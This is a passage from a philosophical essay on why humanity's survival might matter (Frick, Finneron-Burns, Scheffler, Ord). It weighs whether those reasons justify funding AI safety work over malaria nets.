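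In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts this explanation with the idea that we should have as many happy people as possible. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art might be. He has in mind our capacity to use language, reason, respond to moral reasons, and create art and science. We can cherish such a thing without wanting more of it. On this view, a future with 10¹⁶ people isn't automatically better than one with fewer people who keep humanity going.

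Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, points out that this works better for the Great Sphinx than for people. The Sphinx can last for thousands of years without a replacement, but humanity, like a forest, survives only if new members replace the old. So Frick's view does need to include a reason to create some new people, though not as many as possible, and it is unclear how many would be enough.

Finneron-Burns also asks what would be lost if conscious machines took over our art and science. If humanity matters only because of what it can do, very little might be lost. Derek Shiller, a philosopher she cites, argues that we should bring about our own extinction to make room for artificial minds with better lives. Finneron-Burns disagrees, and counts humanity as extinct if machines replace us. She suggests that people may care about their own kind and not just about its abilities. This question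 might arise for an AI takeover, though not for an asteroid that killed everyone, so someone who relies on Frick's argument should say whether the machines' achievements would count.

Frick thinks we have reason to preserve humanity in a flourishing state, not to keep it going no matter what. His argument therefore gives little support to prolonging the miserable future in Pettigrew's example. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, criticises the utilitarian view for failing to explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not, since a dystopia could contain more total happiness.

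Even if humanity has final value, a donor still has to estimate how much her money reduces the probability of extinction, and weigh humanity's survival against the lives of children. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, AI safety matches bed nets only if averting extinction is worth 20 billion lives, the same figure as in the calculation with a ceiling on value. The people alive today account for 8.2 billion. Humanity's own value would have to make up the other 11.8 billion, about 1.4 times the value of everyone alive.

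Someone could reasonably believe that. If AI safety were a thousand times less effective, humanity's own value would have to equal that of about 20 trillion lives, which is much harder to believe. The mugger can't use this argument to raise his offer, since there is only one humanity to save. But Frick's argument doesn't provide a figure, and Finneron-Burns is unsure whether the value of humanity could outweigh serious suffering among living people. The argument supports AI safety over most work on climate change only to the extent that climate change is less likely than AI to end humanity.

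Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to value humanity's survival that depends more on our own lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks us to imagine learning that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after we die peacefully of old age. He thinks many of our projects would then seem pointless. For example, a researcher might lose interest in a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to develop, and even reading or music might mean less to us. If he is right, we depend on people who don't exist yet to make our present lives worthwhile.

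Curran leaves reasons of this kind out of her argument because they concern what is good for us rather than what we owe to future people. These reasons also fit well with counting only people alive today. If each living person valued humanity's survival as much as their own life, extinction would be twice as bad as the loss of 8.2 billion lives. Using the same lower bound, $1 billion of AI safety work would then do as much good as saving 164,000 people, slightly less than the nets would do.

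Scheffler's argument probably doesn't require a future of millions of years. A cancer researcher needs a few generations of patients, and a novelist may be satisfied with a few centuries of readers. This limits the stakes, but it also means the argument supports preventing a near-term catastrophe much better than it supports making civilisation last as long as possible. The argument also still requires a guess about how much the money spent on reducing risk would reduce it.

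In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord adds reasons that concern the past, drawing on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. We can't repay the roughly 10,000 generations before us for what they learned and built, but we can pass it on. Ord also argues that a civilisation that takes risks with its entire future lacks prudence. He thinks humanity may also matter on a cosmic scale, because we know of no other beings who can respond to moral reasons and try to do what is best.

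These reasons don't depend on how many people will live in the future. Ord has also argued that they needn't require huge sacrifices, because a moral theory can limit what it demands of living people. Shulman and Thornley accept that some longtermist arguments avoid excessive demands, but reply that a government can't use those arguments to determine how much risk each billion dollars has to remove.

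Ord wrote that the world spent less than 0.001% of its output on existential risks, and proposed increasing this at least a hundredfold, to more than people spend on ice cream. That seems modest for a danger to the whole human race. But the reason to choose a hundredfold increase over a tenfold one has to come from an estimate of what the money would achieve, not from gratitude to our ancestors.

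A duty to past generations does not clearly require donors to fund AI safety before malaria nets. A duty not to be the generation that ends humanity applies mainly to the people who could end it, such as AI developers and the governments that regulate them. Our ancestors also left us medicine, and a donor who wants to pass on what they gave us can do so by protecting a child from malaria.
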